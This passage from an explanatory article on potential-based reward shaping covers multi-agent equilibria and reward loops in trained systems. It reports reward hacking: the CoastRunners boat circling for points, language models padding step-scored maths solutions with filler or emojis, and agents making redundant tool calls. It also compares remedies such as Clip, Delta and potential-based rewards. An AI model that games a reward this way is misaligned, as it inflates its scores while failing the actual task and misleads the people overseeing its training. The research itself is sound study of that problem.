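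PIES found the shortest route despite the bad expert and learned faster with good advice on the larger grid and the cart and pole. But Behboudian and colleagues chose how fast ξ fell according to the quality of the advice. On the small grid, ξ reached 0 after 5 episodes for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess how fast to lower ξ. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) accepts their correction and discusses PIES and two newer methods, PBIM and GRM, as the field's most recent approaches.

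### Several agents learning together

With several agents there may be no single best policy, because what is best for one depends on what the others do. Researchers look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) proved that potential-based shaping preserves these equilibria. Whatever the others do, shaping subtracts the potential of the starting state from an agent's total reward, so its best response stays the same. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi independently proved that the equilibria are preserved even if each agent has its own potential.

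The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a two-agent game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky branch, each agent picks one of two actions, and they receive 10 if their choices match and −10 if they don't. Matching and playing safe are both equilibria, but failing to match isn't, because the first agent could do better by switching to the safe branch.

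Agents without shaping learned to match in 72 of 100 runs. With a potential that rose towards the matching outcome, they learned to match in every run. With one that rose towards the mismatch, they never learned to match and settled on the safe branch. None of the potentials made them settle on the mismatch, but a plain bonus of 30 for reaching it did.

A bad potential can therefore do permanent harm when several agents learn together, whereas it only delays a single agent that eventually finds the optimal policy. Shaping changes how each agent explores, and its early choices change what the others experience, so the group may settle on a different equilibrium. The effect is hard to predict. In their 2012 paper, Devlin and Kudenko used a version of the game with a safe payment of 5, and agents without shaping learned to match less than 10% of the time. Random, constantly changing potentials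 increased this share, even when they favoured the mismatch.

End states also matter in games. Devlin and Kudenko's game returned to its first state after each reward, so the agents lost any potential they had gained. Grześ considered a version of this game that stops after two moves, with a potential of M for the mismatch and 0 elsewhere. Without discounting, the mismatch is then worth M − 10 to each agent. If M is above 20, this is better than matching, and the mismatch becomes a new equilibrium.

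### When the learner is only approximate

Q-learning with a table finds the optimal policy if it tries every action in every state often enough and reduces its learning rate properly. Most current learners use neural networks and stop after a fixed amount of training, so they aren't guaranteed to find it. The theorem guarantees that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but agents trained with and without shaping may still end training with different policies.

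*Policy-gradient* methods adjust a policy in small steps in the direction that raises its expected reward. To reduce noise, they often subtract a *baseline*, a number that depends on the state but not the action. Canonaco and colleagues proved that, with exact values and a potential of 0 at the end of each run, shaping with Φ has the same effect as using Φ as a baseline. The average direction of the update doesn't change, so a policy that no small adjustment can improve is stuck with or without shaping. In practice the agent works from samples and estimated values, and shaping can make a difference by changing the noise in both.

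Shaped values may also be harder for a network to represent. Suppose the network can represent only straight-line functions of the cell number, and the unshaped values lie on a straight line. A potential with a sudden jump produces shaped values that the network can't fit, and the resulting errors may make a worse action look better. The theorem applies to exact values, so it doesn't rule this out.

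Practitioners also depart from the formula when that works better. Canonaco and colleagues did so in some of their video game experiments, and Jeon and colleagues did so when they left the discount out of their robots' potentials. Such a change may well improve the result, but the evidence for it then has to come from experiments.

### A mistake in the task reward

Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that shaping preserves the optimal policies for the task reward the designer wrote. Suppose a designer wants the bicycle to reach the goal but keeps the reward from the balancing task, −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. To guide the agent, the designer adds a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal. With discounting, an agent that starts 1,000 metres away collects shaping rewards that total 1,000 whether it rides straight to the goal or circles forever. It never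 falls in either case, so both policies are optimal, as they were before shaping.

The potential may still make the agent more likely to ride to the goal, because early in training it rewards each step in that direction. But it can't make reaching the goal worth more than circling. Müller and Kudenko say more generally that the task reward has to give the agent a reason to finish in a goal state, because potential-based shaping cannot.

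Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy even when the task reward favours the wrong behaviour. If a soccer player's task reward counted touches of the ball, vibrating against it could be the optimal policy, and a good potential would help the player learn to do this sooner. The designer would have to change the task reward.

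## Do bonus loops still appear in trained systems?

Researchers have kept finding bonus loops in trained systems, most recently in November 2026. Many of the newer cases involve language models that earn a reward for each step of a solution, but the best-known case is a boat race from 2016.

### A boat that circled a lagoon

OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress round the course. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the company had assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it turned in a large circle, knocking over three targets and timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong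 way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

OpenAI adds that the agent scored higher by circling than it could have by completing the course normally. The boat is therefore a clearer example than the bicycle of a loop that earns more reward than reaching the goal, because the bicycle agent would probably have earned more by riding straight.

DeepMind (2020) classifies the points as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. This is consistent with the boat's circling, but it implies a separate task reward for finishing, which OpenAI does not mention. A potential based on the number of targets currently knocked over would remove the benefit of circling, but it would not reward finishing.

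### The bicycle's bonus in a grid world

In their 2026 experiments with walls and lava, Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tested a bonus very similar to the one used for the bicycle. Twenty agents received the increase in the straight-line potential whenever a move brought them closer to the goal, and lost nothing when they moved away. None of them learned its task, and when they always took their preferred action, almost every test episode contained a loop. Most agents given a potential-based bonus computed from the same distances did learn.

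Here looping was worth more than reaching the goal. Pacing between two neighbouring cells earns up to 0.118 per lap, and each lap takes six actions because the agent has to turn round at each end. At γ = 0.99, pacing forever is worth about 2, while finishing from next to the goal is worth about 1.1, including the last bonus. The looping agents also ended only 8% of their early training episodes in the lava, about a third of the share for unshaped agents.

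Language models can make the same mistake when they write reward functions. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote rewards for an agent that had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One of its functions added 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed the task about 5% of the time.

The researchers had built an alarm for this pattern. When an agent earns a high reward but succeeds less than 20% of the time, the alarm prompts the language model to revise its reward function. It caught the circling agent. But in a small test on another task, average success rose from 71% to 100% when they turned the alarm off, so it may also have triggered harmful revisions of rewards that were working.

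### Why summed step scores reward padding

A language model can write its solution to a maths problem as a series of steps. If training rewards only a correct final answer, the credit assignment problem arises again. Some researchers therefore add a *process reward model*, a second network that scores each step for correctness, often between 0 and 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the sum of these scores. If every score is positive, every extra step raises the total, whether or not the solution needs it. A pointless remark can score well because it contains no error, and the model can repeat it.

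If the process reward model also gives the repeated remark a good score, the effect is the same as that of a positive reward cycle. It is not strictly a cycle, because the state is all the text so far, which only gets longer, so the model never returns to an earlier state.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, observed this in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A correct answer earned 5 points and each step earned up to 1, so six steps scored at 0.9 earned more than a correct answer. Before training, the model solved 24.9% of the competition problems in the MATH dataset. Training on answers alone raised this to 30.6%. When they added the step scores, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions, and solutions became much longer.

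In one example, the trained model was given a question about the tenth term of a number sequence. It began with steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and later wrote steps that were only a single word or an emoji. Some late steps scored as little as 0.12 but still added to the total, which reached 146. Since no step could earn more than 1, the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

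Gao and colleagues also checked the incentive without training. They inserted meaningless steps or copies of an intermediate step into a correct solution, and the padded versions received far higher total rewards than the original.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that training on summed scores collapsed after only 25 updates. Their model learned to write preliminary thinking, which scored well, and to leave out the solution, where it might make errors. By update 80, its average accuracy on five sets of maths problems had dropped from 39.5% before training to about 30%.

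### Remedies compared on one solution

Suppose a correct four-step solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9. The model then inserts ten filler steps before the last one, each with a score of 0.95. The table gives the total reward for the steps, without the reward for the answer:

| Rule | Four steps | With ten filler steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | 3.4 | 12.9 |
| Average score | 0.85 | 0.92 |
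| Clip, with a threshold of 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum score | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Potential-based, with potential 0 at the end | 0 | 0 |

Averaging step scores limits the total reward but still rewards filler that scores above the solution's average. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried a reward that gave 40% of the weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to a verdict on the whole solution. If 6 of 10 steps are correct, adding ten correct but useless ones raises the share from 60% to 80% and the reward by 0.08. They also trained a model on the verdict alone, which gives no direct credit for extra steps. It averaged 47.4% on six sets of maths problems, against 43.9% for a model trained on checked answers.

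*Clip* and *Delta* come from Gao and colleagues. Clip subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with 0, so good steps receive no reward and poor ones receive a negative reward. The subtraction is essential because capping the scores at 0.8 alone would still give the padded solution a total of 11.1, compared with 3.1 for the original.

Delta sets each step's reward to its score minus the next step's score. The exceptions are the second-to-last step, which gets its full score, and the last step, which gets nothing because the reward for the answer already covers it. The rewards for the four steps in the example are 0.2, −0.2, 0.9 and 0. Every score except the first cancels, as in the telescoping sum, so the total stays at 0.9 however many steps the model inserts.

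Both rules stopped the collapse. Accuracy on MATH was 30.3% with Clip, 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with both. These are all far above 11.2%, but training on answers alone had already reached 30.6%, so the repaired step scores added less than one percentage point for this model.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum of the step scores with their minimum. Every step up to the worst one receives the worst step's score as its return, and later steps receive 0. With step scores as the only reward, their 7-billion-parameter maths model averaged 49.3% accuracy, compared with 48.3% for training on answers alone. When they also checked the answers to a tenth of the problems, it reached 53.3%. Training with step scores needed about 30% as many updates to match the accuracy of training on answers.

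In practice they used a smooth approximation to the minimum, which still rewards padding slightly. At their sharpness setting of 0.1, the ten filler steps would raise the total in the example from 0.76 to 0.83. But the total can never exceed the highest single score, so the model has little to gain by padding further.

### Which remedies meet the 1999 conditions?

Only the last row of the table uses potential-based shaping. Its potential is the score of the latest step, and it is 0 for both the question alone and the finished solution. Each step earns the change in potential, so the rewards are 0.9, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.9, which add up to 0.

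The requirement that the potential be 0 at the end is especially important for text. Only one sequence of steps leads to any given text, so any reward for a step can be written as a difference in some potential. For example, let the potential of an unfinished solution be the sum of its scores so far. Without discounting, the reward for each new step is then its own score, so the padding reward has the 1999 form. It fails the conditions because the finished solution keeps its potential instead of dropping to 0. If the potential did drop to 0, the last step would subtract everything the padding had added.

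Delta is close to the 1999 form. If the potential is minus the latest score, the 1999 formula gives −0.9, 0.2, −0.2 and 0.9. Delta drops the first of these rewards and moves the others one step earlier, so the total depends on the score of the first step, and the model chooses that step. Suppose one opening leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and scores 0.3, while another does so 50% of the time and scores 0.9. If a correct answer earns 5, the expected reward is 3.3 for the first opening and 3.4 for the second, so the model should choose the second even though it is less likely to succeed.

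Delta departs from the formula for a good reason. Canonaco and colleagues proved that an exact potential doesn't change the average direction of policy-gradient updates, so under the formula the scores could help only by changing the noise in those updates. Delta instead credits each step with its own score, which provides a signal but gives up the guarantee.

Clip isn't potential-based either. Later rewards never cancel its penalties, so the model has an incentive to avoid any step that the process reward model scores low, including a necessary one. Taking the minimum is even further from the theorem, which concerns summed rewards.

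### Repetition in 2026

Newer reports describe similar behaviour in other tasks. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques and earned a process reward when they resembled human ones. At first this reward measured *recall*, the share of the human points that the model also made. Extra critiques could never lower it, so the model wrote far too many. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalises critiques with no human counterpart. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then had the program that compared the critiques check for repeated arguments first.

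In *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards* (2026), a reward for longer reasoning led a chart-reading model to fill space with line breaks or copies of a redundant step. Training sometimes collapsed and never recovered. The researchers responded by encouraging longer answers gradually.

The most detailed recent case involves a language-model *agent*, which works on a task over many turns using software tools. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. A second model scored every turn, which at first improved tool use and encouraged the agent to look at its footage. Later the agent made more and more redundant tool calls. Its process reward kept rising, but it completed fewer tasks and its edits got worse.

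Zhao and colleagues computed this reward by comparing each turn's score with the scores for the same turn number in other attempts at the task, rather than by simply adding up the scores. An extra turn therefore did not automatically earn a positive amount. But a redundant call could still earn credit if the scoring model rated it highly, even if it brought the trailer no closer to completion. The loop is therefore less direct than in the maths experiments.

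Phasing out the process reward preserved its benefit. The reward had its full weight for 20 updates, fell to zero over the next 10 and stayed there for the last 20. The overall score was 0.447 out of 1, compared with 0.413 for training on finished edits alone and 0.284 before training. Most of the gain came from the longest task, which took more than 60 turns on average. Like PIES, this schedule removes the advice before training ends.

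Two surveys, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), list unnecessary steps as a known problem in reasoning training. The 2026 survey attributes its list to papers by Cheng and Gao, apparently the two described above, so it adds little independent evidence. Developers who fix a loop during training may never report it, so it is hard to tell how common such loops are. The maths and video experiments used models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the largest current models.

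### Potentials for language-model agents

Several 2026 papers apply the 1999 formula to language models. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) turns a language model's feedback into a potential for another agent. It contrasts this method with Eureka and Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward function directly, with no guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same.

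*TACO* (2026) uses a difference in potential to judge whether a tool call helped. The trainer tests the model's answer before and after the call, and the reward is the change in correctness. A call that turns a wrong answer into a right one earns 1, and a later call that leaves it right earns 0, so repeating a useless call earns nothing. The paper cites the 1999 theorem to support the form of its reward but does not claim the full guarantee, because training rescales rewards across groups of attempts and the test only approximates a state's value.

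*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimates potentials from the agent's own attempts. It runs the same task several times and groups the moments when the agent saw the same thing. A situation's potential is the average return that followed it. An action earns credit for the rise in potential it causes, even if the attempt later fails. In one failed attempt to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, the agent received more credit for opening the cabinet than for the detours that followed.

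Zheng and colleagues' method sets γ to 1 by default, so the potential differences along a detour that returns to an earlier situation cancel. But the method rescales these differences separately in each situation and uses them to adjust the training signal, not the reward. Zheng and colleagues state that it does not have the 1999 guarantee.

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) claims that its shaping preserves the optimal policy. Its potential is a score for the quality of the reasoning so far. The differences in potential between steps add up to a single bonus, the score of the complete response, so the trainer never has to score the intermediate steps. Splitting a response into more steps cannot increase this bonus. But the finished response keeps its potential, as in Grześ's example with two endings. Two correct answers with the same task reward can therefore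 earn different totals, so the set of optimal policies can change. A correct answer still earns more than a wrong one if the bonus varies by less than the reward for being correct, but the 1999 theorem does not guarantee this.
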